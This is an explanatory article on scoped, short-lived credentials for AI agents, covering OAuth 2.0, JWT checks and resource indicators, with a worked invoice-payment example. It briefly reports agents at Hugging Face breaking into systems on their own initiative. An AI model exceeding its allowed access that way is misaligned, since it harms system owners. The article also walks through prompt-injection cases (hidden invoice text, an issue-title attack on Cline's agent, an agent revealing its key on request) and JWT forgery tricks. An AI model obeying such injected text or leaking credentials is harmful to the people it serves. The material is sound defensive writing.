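# Short-lived, scoped credentials between AI agents: OAuth 2.0 tokens, JWTs and SPIFFE workload identity

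## How do AI agents prove who they are and what they may do?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and acts on the model's output by calling tools, online services or other agents. Businesses use agents to answer support tickets, write software and handle purchasing. Most of what an agent does for its user ends in a request to another system, such as a database or a bank. That system accepts or refuses the request largely based on a credential, which is data the caller sends to show who it is, what it may do, or both.

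Programs used credentials long before AI agents existed. Engineers already have OAuth 2.0, a standard way to give a program limited access to a service; JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed sets of claims that a service can check without calling the issuer; and SPIFFE, an open standard that gives running programs an identity without a stored password. Agents differ from earlier programs in that their next action depends on the text they have just read. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) listed all three among the standards that might secure agents. They also asked the public which controls could limit the damage after an attacker has slipped instructions into an agent's input.

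### The agent's loop

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes an agent's work as a series of steps. First, a user or another system sends a request. The agent program then assembles a context and sends it to the model. The context may include the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model's output guides which tool the program calls. The program can then add the result to the context and send the updated context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's output or the program's own logic ends the task. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

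The model produces text, while the program holds the credentials and sends the requests. Kasselman and colleagues would forbid any arrangement in which the model can see a credential, because an attacker could then get the model to output it. Hiding credentials from the model keeps them secret but doesn't prevent it from requesting a harmful call, to which the program will attach the right credential.

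The tool an agent calls may itself be an agent. The caller sends a request and gets a reply, much as it would from a database, but the second agent runs its own loop to produce that reply, with its own context and tools. Agents can therefore act as both clients and servers, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. An agent in the middle of a chain has to check its caller's credentials and present credentials to whatever it calls next.

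### Why text can redirect an agent

A model receives everything in its context, including a user's request and a sentence from a stranger's PDF, as one sequence of the same kind of input, and it has to work out which parts are instructions. Developers can label the parts and train models to respect the labels, but models do not always do so. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in an agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is "indirect" when the text is in content that the agent reads in the course of its work. The attacker then needs no access to the conversation between user and agent and, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), only has to put content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record.

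*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no trace of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a successful attack used a fake marketing email to make the assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

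The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually cannot, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success, and an attacker could easily send 140 documents from a supplier's mailbox.

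Longer tasks give an attacker more places to hide text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks in isolated test machines, with instructions planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. The range is more useful to a designer than the average, which mixes small or old models such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo with much stronger ones such as GPT-5.4. On a subset of cases chosen because attacks often succeeded there, protective instructions in the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate filtering models left it at about 44%.

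Some AI companies concede that they may never stop agents from following a stranger's instructions, CyberScoop reports. Anyone who connects agents to money or private data has to plan for that happening, and the damage depends heavily on which credentials the agent can use.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. For example, a bank that receives a payment request from an agent must confirm that the request comes from the company's payments agent, then check that this agent may make this payment. Authentication only identifies the parties, so the service must still decide, as South puts it, whether the agent may perform this action, on behalf of this person or organisation, at this time.

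When an agent acts for a person, the service must authenticate both the agent and the person, and it also needs evidence that the person delegated the task. Many people instead give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, criticises this practice because it destroys accountability, since the service cannot tell the agent's actions from its owner's.

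An agent hijacked by prompt injection will still pass every authentication check, because it is the same program, running on the same machine with the same key. Only the source of its instructions has changed. Any limit on the damage therefore has to come from authorization or from a control outside the credential system.

### What a caller can present

The simplest credential is a static key, a secret string that stays valid until someone replaces it. The usual example is an API key, which a service issues to programs that call it. These keys are popular because a developer can paste one into a configuration file and have the agent working within minutes. NIST objects that such keys give broad access to a service and often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for agent identity, meaning a common solution that engineers should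 avoid.

A static key is also a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever presents it. The service checks the key but not who sent it. Many OAuth tokens work the same way, although they may last only minutes, while a static key lasts for years. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but until it expires, the copy works as well as the original.

Public-key signatures let a caller prove that it holds a secret without sending the secret. The caller has two mathematically related keys, a private key that it keeps to itself and a public key that anyone may have. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if anyone changes the message afterwards. An eavesdropper who copies one signed message cannot sign a different one.

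A signature shows only that the sender holds a certain private key. Systems use certificates to connect that key with a name. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to, say, the payments agent, and it carries an expiry date and the signature of an authority the receiver already trusts. Certificates don't need to be secret, because a copied one is useless without the matching private key.

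Mutual TLS (mTLS) uses certificates to prove the identity of both ends of a network connection before any request passes between them. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the site has to prove its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends mTLS for every call between agents and from agents to services. But many networks route traffic through intermediaries that end one connection and open another, and the original caller's proof of identity is lost in the process. mTLS on its own also only authenticates callers, so a service still needs rules about what each one may do.

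### Dana's invoice

Suppose Dana, who works in a company's accounts department, asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €480. Three agents share the work: a coordinator divides up Dana's request, a reader extracts the details from the supplier's document, and a payments agent calls the bank. These roles resemble the "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" that the Australian Signals Directorate suggests for separating duties. The supplier's document is untrusted because somebody outside the company wrote it.

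The company began with the quickest set-up, a single API key that its document store, its agents and its bank connection all accept. All three agents hold a copy.

| Call | What the task requires | Credential sent |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to coordinator | Ask for payment of one invoice | Dana's own login |
| Coordinator to reader | Ask for the details of that invoice | Shared API key |
| Reader to document store | Open that invoice | Shared API key |
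| Coordinator to payments agent | Ask for one payment of €480 | Shared API key |
| Payments agent to bank | Pay €480 to the supplier | Shared API key |

The middle column changes from row to row, but the agents' credential stays the same. Now suppose the invoice contains white text on a white background with instructions to send €9,000 to another account. If the reader's model follows them, how far the attack gets depends on the reader's tools. An agent that can run shell commands, like those in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, can send requests to any network address it can reach. With that ability, the reader can call the bank directly using the shared key. The key is valid, and the bank can't tell the reader from the payments agent.

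A reader whose only tool is "open document" is much harder to misuse in this way, but the company's API key may still leak if the tool can open the file that contains it. Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which a comment planted in a program file led an agent to upload a private key to the attacker. A thief who has the company's API key can use it without the agent.

### Lateral movement and reach

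Security specialists call the step from the reader to the bank "lateral movement", which means using access to one system to gain access to others. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its support-ticket sorting agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, exploits permission checks that the agent made earlier and never repeated, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The ticket agent did not need access to refunds, but nothing in its environment separated it from the agents that handled them.

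An agent's reach, often called its blast radius, is everything an attacker can do or access after taking it over. The reader agent only needs permission to open one file, but with the shared key its reach includes every document in the store, both of the other agents and the company's bank account. According to a proposal posted with the IETF (2026) for a service that would hold credentials on agents' behalf, a compromised agent can use every credential it has been given, including those left over from finished tasks.

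A hijacked agent can also extend its reach without a credential if other agents trust its output. For example, a hijacked reader can return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's, and the coordinator will pass it on if it doesn't check the reader's reports.

### Credentials for a single interaction

The alternative to the shared key is an interaction-scoped credential, which works only for one task, between specific parties, for a few minutes. For Dana's invoice, the reader would receive a credential to open that one document, which only the document store accepts and which expires after, say, five minutes. The payments agent would receive a different credential, which the bank accepts only for a single payment of €480 to the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job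 is complete.

In *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, an experimental proposal to the IETF, Coetzee (2026) also argues for narrowing an agent's authority. A company that gives an agent the role of "payments clerk" gives it the role's full authority for every action, including any it takes after being hijacked. Under Coetzee's scheme, the authority exists only inside a short-lived token tied to one declared action.

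With these credentials, the hidden text in the invoice can do much less harm. The hijacked reader can still try to call the bank, but the bank will reject a credential issued for the document store. The reader also cannot open the company's other invoices. The false account number is still a danger. If the coordinator copies it from the reader's report into its request for the payment credential, the bank will receive a valid credential to pay the attacker €480. To prevent that, the company has to take the account number from its own supplier records and treat the one on the invoice as unverified.

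## Why is a shared static key dangerous when an agent can be hijacked?

An attacker who hijacks the reader agent in Dana's company can exploit the shared API key in two ways. The attacker can steal the key by getting the reader to send out a copy, perhaps inside a web request, and then use the copy from another computer. The attacker can also use the key without it leaving the company, by getting the reader's model to request a payment. The reader's program then sends the request with the key attached.

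Theft and use in place require different defences. A thief who has copied the key no longer needs the agent, so they can still call the bank after the company deletes the malicious invoice and shuts the reader down. They can also write any request directly, without having to fool a model each time. An attacker who uses the key in place, through the hijacked reader, can do only what the reader's tools allow and loses access when the company stops the reader. But these requests come from the right program on the right machine, so a credential that works only on that machine would stop the thief but not the hijacked reader.

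Attackers already try to use agents' credentials without stealing them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. If an agent sends the payment, the attacker gets the money without ever seeing the agent's credentials.

### What the shared key gives the attacker

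The shared key is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it. If the reader leaks it, an attacker can immediately call the bank from a laptop in another country, and the bank will treat the call as the company's. Some services let customers restrict a key to certain network addresses, which blocks the laptop but not a hijacked reader calling from a permitted address. The key can also leak from the document store. The reader sends the key itself, not a signature made with it, every time it opens a file, so anyone who breaks into the document store can collect a key that also works at the bank.

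The key also doesn't expire. Dana's task takes a few minutes, but a key copied during that time will still work months later unless someone replaces it, so the thief can wait for a quiet moment to use it or sell it. A permanent key also helps an attacker who never copies it. The reader holds the key even when nobody has asked for a payment, so a malicious document can trigger one at any time.

The key also grants far more access than the reader's task requires, which makes both theft and use in place worse. The attacker doesn't need to defeat a permission check to get from the invoice to the bank, because the company already gave the key that access.

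Three agents hold copies of the key, so an attacker can target whichever is easiest to fool. If each agent had an independent 2% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 6%. Sharing also makes the key hard to replace, because staff have to update every agent and both services at about the same time, and any agent they miss stops working.

When €9,000 leaves the account, the bank's log shows only that someone used the company's key. That could have been the payments agent making a mistake, the hijacked reader or a thief. The company cannot cut off one of them without cancelling the key, which stops all three agents, so staff may hesitate while the attacker carries on.

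Giving each agent its own static key would solve part of this problem. The bank could refuse the reader's key, its log would show which agent's key the caller used, and the company could cancel one key without stopping the other agents. But a stolen payments key would still work for years for anyone who had it.

### An agent that revealed its key on request

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lost a key in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a web app that AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but the login check failed open, meaning that the app let everyone in when the check broke. The server stayed open to the internet for several days.

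METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching public lists of newly registered websites. The attacker then asked an agent for the API key it used to call AI models, and the agent revealed it. Any user of the app could have typed such a request. Unlike indirect prompt injection, the attack did not involve hiding instructions in a document. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume model credits with a market value of about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

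METR took a long time to notice the theft. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and to spurious error messages from large evaluations. The credits were free, so nothing naturally limited spending, and at the time METR had no way to set a limit on the key. The thief's requests also carried the same key as METR's own work.

The key's narrow scope limited the damage. It gave access only to public models, and METR kept the credentials for unreleased models behind separate barriers. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. It has since added spending alerts where possible and shortened its credentials' lifetimes.

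Keeping the key out of the model's reach, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, would have made the attacker's request fail. But the attacker might still have gotten the key, because they also added their own login credential to the server, and someone with that much access can often search its files.

### An issue title that opened a route to publishing tokens

A case at Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, shows how text that an agent reads can lead to a stolen credential. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the agent could run shell commands while analysing it. An attacker could therefore get the agent to run code by putting instructions in an issue's title. In *Clinejection* (2026),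 Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw and testing it on a copy of Cline's repository, where the agent ran the planted code every time.

The agent's GitHub permissions let it only read the code and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed to it was the key it used to call Claude. A separate nightly job held the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline. But the two jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files so jobs don't have to download them again. Code running in the agent's job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, it would run the attacker's code, which could copy the publishing tokens.

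Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. That version contained no malicious code, but it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

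It is not certain how the thief got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the start of February, and he considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, though he could not confirm it. A security newsletter, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, states outright that the attacker exploited the agent. Even on that account, the injected text only got the attacker's code running, and that code took the token rather than the agent handing it over.

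Restricting the agent's permissions was sensible, but it could not stop the attack from moving through the cache to a job with stronger credentials. The npm token still worked eight days after the disclosure because it did not expire and nobody had revoked it. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. That change would have prevented the publication on 17 February, but an attacker with code inside the nightly job could still use a short-lived token while the job runs.

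### Stolen OAuth tokens at Salesloft Drift

Companies that replace API keys with OAuth can still have their credentials stolen. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, handles enquiries on business websites and passes them to the businesses' customer-record systems, which it accesses with OAuth tokens held by Salesloft. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft traced the theft of these tokens to attackers who had access to its GitHub account as early as March 2025. The attackers later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, without needing to hijack the chat agent with text.

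*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a company whose software stores sales and support records. They then searched the data for further credentials, including passwords and Amazon cloud keys. CyberScoop quotes Larsen, an analyst at Google, as saying that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, a figure that may include some that lost no data. The attackers also held tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

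These tokens had several of the weaknesses of a static key. They worked from the attackers' own machines, and their access was broad enough for the attackers to query customers' accounts, user lists and support cases. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when old ones expire. A short-lived access token offers little protection if the thief can renew it. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, says attacks with valid tokens often go undetected because the attacker stays within the user's existing access.

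OAuth did help contain the damage. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but their tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. A stolen administrator password could have exposed far more.

### How long leaked secrets stay valid

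People are slow to replace leaked keys. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the secrets that had leaked by 2022 and were valid then, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% still worked a year later. It also reports that 77% of secrets leaked in 2025 remained valid. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. But it gives a plausible explanation, which is that teams leave old keys in place because replacing them might break a working system.

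Agents have added to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

University researchers found long exposures too. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The method favours long exposures, because a snapshot from September 2025 misses any key that leaked and stopped working before then. After the researchers alerted the affected organisations, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks, so many owners had probably not known about the leak.

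Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches gives a much shorter time: organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked on GitHub, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). A chart reproduced by GitGuardian shows that this figure is based on only 141 cases. If Verizon counted only leaks that someone eventually fixed, its result is compatible with GitGuardian's, which includes secrets nobody ever replaced.

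Security expertise doesn't guarantee a quick response either. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months. Even 94 days would be enough for most thieves, since the attackers in the Drift case exported their data in about ten.

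### Will agents remain open to injection?

Prompt injection still works against AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Ending prompt injection would make static keys less dangerous, but some danger would remain because agents can also break into systems on their own initiative. OpenAI's agents did so at the AI company Hugging Face, in an incident examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

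Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that prompt injection will remain a problem for agents that work without supervision. The usual defences try to separate instructions from data, but an attacker can lie without giving any instructions. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request if the statement is true and refuse if it is false, but the email reads the same either way.

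They prove a short theorem about such cases. Suppose an agent has exactly the same information in an honest case and in an attack, and acts with probability *p*. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or higher, however capable the model is. For example, Dana's company might receive an invoice with a new account number and a note that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent can't check such invoices and pays 30% of them, it will pay 30% of the fraudulent ones and refuse 70% of the honest ones.

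Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well lies work by having one model write emails to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that its user had not authorised. In each of three attempts, the attacking model could revise its email up to 15 times, using feedback on what had failed. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The best emails also worked unchanged 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

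Those rates probably overstate the risk to a cautious company. The attacking model had a copy of the assistant's instructions, which real attackers may lack. The instructions also told the assistant to send emails when appropriate without asking the user first, which ruled out one of the simplest defences.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the best reply to the argument in their own appendix. The theorem applies only when the agent cannot tell the honest case from the attack, and a reliable check can remove that uncertainty. For instance, searching the user's sent mail could expose a forged quotation. But they also point out that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each check covers only some of them.

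Their broader account of injection draws on contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where people shared it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether the theory needs revising or replacing for agents, which may work across many settings at once. The theorem doesn't depend on how that disagreement is resolved, because it takes as given which actions are appropriate.

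How much checks help depends on the agent's job. A payments agent acts on a few facts, such as the payee, the amount and the approval, and a company can compare each with its own records. A general assistant that acts on whatever arrives in an inbox faces far more claims than anyone can prepare checks for. Dana's reader must read whatever suppliers send, so the company should expect some injections to succeed against it, but can still make sure the reader never holds a key that works at the bank.

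## How does an OAuth 2.0 token limit what an agent can do?

With OAuth 2.0, Dana's company could replace the shared key with a separate access token for each service that an agent calls. An authorization server issues these tokens and limits what the agent may do, where, and for how long. The service that receives a token enforces those limits. Both the server and the service are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules without interpreting the supplier's invoice, so hidden text in the invoice can change what the agent requests but not the rules those programs apply.

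The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012 and has since tightened its advice. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the current security guidance, and *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) has begun extending it to newer threats. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) combines the original standard with later fixes and leaves out features that proved insecure, including one that let a program collect the user's password and exchange it for a token. The working group planned to submit the OAuth 2.1 draft for approval in December 2026.

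### The four roles

OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner can grant access to something, such as a bank account. The client is the program that requests access. The authorization server authenticates the owner, decides whether to allow the request and issues the token. The resource server holds the resource and accepts tokens from clients.

Dana is the resource owner for the payment, because the company has authorised her to approve payments from its account. For simplicity, suppose the company runs one authorization server and the bank accepts that server's tokens. A real bank would probably insist on running its own server.

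Agents change roles from call to call. Kasselman and colleagues point out that an agent can itself be a protected resource, in which case other programs need a token to call it.

| Call | Client | Resource server |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the invoice's details | Coordinator | Reader |
| Open the invoice | Reader | Document store |
| Ask for the payment | Coordinator | Payments agent |
| Pay the supplier | Payments agent | Bank |

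The payments agent has to check the coordinator's token and then present a different one to the bank, because the coordinator's token is meant only for the payments agent. It can get the second token through a procedure called token exchange, which swaps the first for it, or by asking Dana directly.

### When Dana approves the payment

An agent that needs a person's permission uses the authorization code flow, which works as follows for the payments agent:

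1. The agent's program generates a long random string, called the code verifier. It also computes a hash of the string, a kind of fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original.
2. The program sends Dana's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier, the hash, the permissions it wants and a return address.
3. The authorization server checks that the return address exactly matches one that the company registered for this agent. Dana logs in and approves or refuses the request.
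4. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The code works once and should expire within ten minutes.
5. The agent sends the code and the original random string straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity. The server hashes the string, compares the result with the hash from step 2 and, if they match, returns an access token.
6. The agent sends the token to the bank with its payment request.

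Dana types her password only into the authorization server's page, so the agent never has it. The access token stays out of her browser, so it can't end up in the browser's history. The authorization code passes through the browser, but a thief who copies it lacks the random string needed to use it. If anyone presents the same code twice, the server must refuse the second request and should cancel any tokens it issued for the first.

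The technique that uses the random string and its hash is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). Lodderstedt and colleagues require it for clients that have no credentials and recommend it for all others. Hardt and colleagues require it for nearly all clients.

A hijacked agent also needs Dana's approval before it can use the bank, since it cannot log in as her. How much this helps depends on what the approval page shows. If it shows only that the payments agent is requesting permission to make payments, Dana will probably agree, and the agent could then send €9,000 to anyone. If the page shows the amount and the payee, she may notice that something is wrong. The authorization server should take those details from the permissions it is about to grant, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading description.

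### When an agent acts for itself

Some jobs run with no user present to approve access. For example, the reader might check the document store every night for new invoices. It can use the client credentials flow, in which it proves its identity to the authorization server and requests a token. The server returns one if the company has already arranged that access.

Traditionally, the agent proves its identity with a client secret, which is a password for a program. The secret is another static key, but the agent sends it only to the authorization server, so an attacker who breaks into the document store won't find it there. Hardt and colleagues recommend public-key methods instead. Kasselman and colleagues rule out long-lived client secrets for agents and recommend short-lived credentials, such as those SPIFFE provides.

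The client credentials flow does less to contain a hijacked agent because the agent can request a new token at any hour without anyone seeing the request. If the payments agent could get bank tokens this way, a malicious invoice arriving at 3 a.m. could trigger a payment while Dana slept. The company would do better to use this flow only for low-risk work, such as reading new invoices, and to require Dana's approval for payments.

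### Inside the payments agent's token

OAuth does not prescribe a format for access tokens, but many authorization servers use JWTs. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, defines a common layout for them. Each token has a header, a set of claims and a signature, separated by full stops. The header and claims are encoded but not normally encrypted, so anyone who obtains the token can read them. After Dana's approval, the payments agent's token might decode to this:

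```
Header
{
  "typ": "at+jwt",
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "key-7"
}

Claims
{
  "iss": "auth.company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "payments-agent",
  "aud": "payments.bank.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796378700,
  "jti": "9f2c41d7"
}

Signature
(a long string of apparently random characters)
```

A real token would usually give full web addresses for `iss` and `aud`.

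| Field | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| `typ` | This JWT is an access token |
| `alg` | The signature uses RS256, a public-key algorithm |
| `kid` | The label of the key that made the signature |
| `iss` | The issuer, which is the company's authorization server |
| `sub` | The person for whom the agent is acting |
| `client_id` | The agent that requested the token |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the only service that should accept the token |
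| `scope` | What the token permits, which is creating payments |
| `iat` | The time of issue, 10:00 UTC on 4 December 2026 |
| `exp` | The expiry time, five minutes later |
| `jti` | A unique identifier for this token |

Both times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The company chose the five-minute lifetime. In Bertocci's sample token, the two times are about 245 days apart, so developers should copy its layout but not its numbers.

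The authorization server signs the header and claims with its private key and publishes the matching public key, so the bank can tell if the agent has changed the scope or the expiry time.

The token names both Dana and the payments agent, so the bank's log can record who delegated the payment and which agent requested it. With the shared key, the log could show neither. When an agent acts for itself, there is no user, so `sub` identifies the agent. If a malicious program can choose its own identifier, it could register as "dana", and a service that checks only `sub` might give it Dana's access. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore advise authorization servers not to let clients choose identifiers that could be confused with a user's.

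### What the bank checks

Bertocci lists the checks that a service must make on each token:

1. The `typ` field identifies the token as an access token.
2. If the token is encrypted, the service can decrypt it.
3. The `iss` claim exactly matches the authorization server that the service trusts.
4. The `aud` claim includes the service's own identifier.
5. The signature is valid under one of the authorization server's keys, and the algorithm is not "none".
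6. The current time is earlier than `exp`.

The service must reject a token that fails any of these checks. If the token passes, the service still has to decide whether the scope covers the request. The order of the checks makes little difference to the outcome, as long as the service verifies the signature before acting on any claim. For the last check, Bertocci allows a few minutes' leeway because computers' clocks can differ. With three minutes of leeway, the payments agent's five-minute token would work for eight minutes.

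An attacker gains most if the bank skips the signature check, because they can then write a token with Dana's name, any scope and any expiry date instead of having to steal one. The JWT format allows "none" as an algorithm, meaning that the token has no signature, and a service that uses whatever algorithm the header names will accept that token.

In a subtler attack, the attacker changes the algorithm named in the header to one that uses the same secret key to make and check signatures. Badly written software then uses the authorization server's public key as that secret. The attacker knows the public key, so they can produce a signature that passes. The bank can prevent both attacks by fixing in advance which algorithms it accepts. It cannot protect itself if someone steals one of the authorization server's private signing keys, because the thief could then forge tokens for every service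 that trusts the server.

The audience check does more than any other check to stop an attacker from using a stolen token at other services. Suppose someone breaks into the document store and collects the tokens that agents send it. If the bank ignores `aud`, it may accept them. The scope check could still stop the attacker if the tokens permit only "documents:read", but it is less reliable when several services use general words such as "read" and "write". If the bank checks the audience, the tokens work only at the document store, which the attacker has already broken into.

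Without the expiry check, a stolen token keeps working until the authorization server retires its signing key, so it is little better than a static key.

The check on `typ` also keeps a service from mistaking proof that Dana logged in for permission to act for her. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, uses similar signed tokens to show that a user has logged in, and the authorization server may sign them with the same keys as access tokens.

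None of these checks tests who sent the token, so stopping a thief requires binding it to a key that only the agent holds.

### Requesting a token for one service

The audience check works only if the authorization server knows which service the agent intends to call. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines how a client names the service in its request. The authorization server should then copy that name into the token's `aud` claim. If the client doesn't name a service, the server uses a default, which it may infer from the requested scopes. If those scopes point to different services, Bertocci advises rejecting the request.

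Resource indicators can also protect against counterfeit services. Suppose hidden text gives the payments agent a false address for the bank. The agent sends its token there, and the attacker tries to use it at the real bank. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that this attack works on clients that learn a service's address while running, as many agents do. In their defence, the client requests a token for the exact address it is about to call. The authorization server can refuse to issue a token for an address it does not know. If it does issue one, the token will be valid only at the counterfeit address, so the real bank will reject it.

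This defence fails if the agent requests a token for the real bank and then sends it to the counterfeit one. To prevent that, the agent's program should send the token to the same address it requested the token for, and not let the model choose where to send it.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also considered having the authorization server give clients a list of safe addresses and trusting them to use no others. They rejected the idea because research had found that many clients implement security checks badly or not at all. The objection is stronger for AI agents, because an attacker may be influencing the program that is supposed to check the list.

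Audience limits add some work, because an agent that calls five services needs five tokens. But separate tokens also let the authorization server give each service only the information it needs.

### From "make payments" to "pay invoice 1182"

A scope is a list of short labels, such as "documents:read" or "payments:create". OAuth leaves each authorization server to define its own labels. An agent can request labels, and the server can grant fewer than it requested.

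The label "payments:create" gives the payments agent far more authority than it needs. For five minutes, the token allows it to pay any amount to anyone. A company could create a label for each permitted amount and payee, but the list would soon become too long to manage.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, offer a more precise method. The client adds a field called `authorization_details`, which describes the permission as structured data. One of their examples is a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. For Dana's invoice, the field could look like this:

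```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "invoice": "1182",
    "maximum": { "amount": "480.00", "currency": "EUR" },
    "payee": "supplier-0047"
  }
]
```

The authorization server can show Dana these details and include them in the token once she approves them. The bank then compares them with the payment request. If the agent asks to send €9,000 or to pay someone else, the bank refuses.

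A maximum of €480 per payment would still allow ten payments of €480 within five minutes, so the bank should also refuse to pay invoice 1182 twice. Alternatively, it could record each token's `jti` and accept each token only once. Bertocci's list of checks doesn't include this, so the bank would have to add it.

In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose putting conditional rules in the same field, such as a rule that allows purchases of up to 50 currency units before 6 p.m. The scope would become an optional outer boundary, and the service would test every request against the rule. These rules could express limits that a fixed list of fields cannot, but every participating service would need software to evaluate them. The proposal is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

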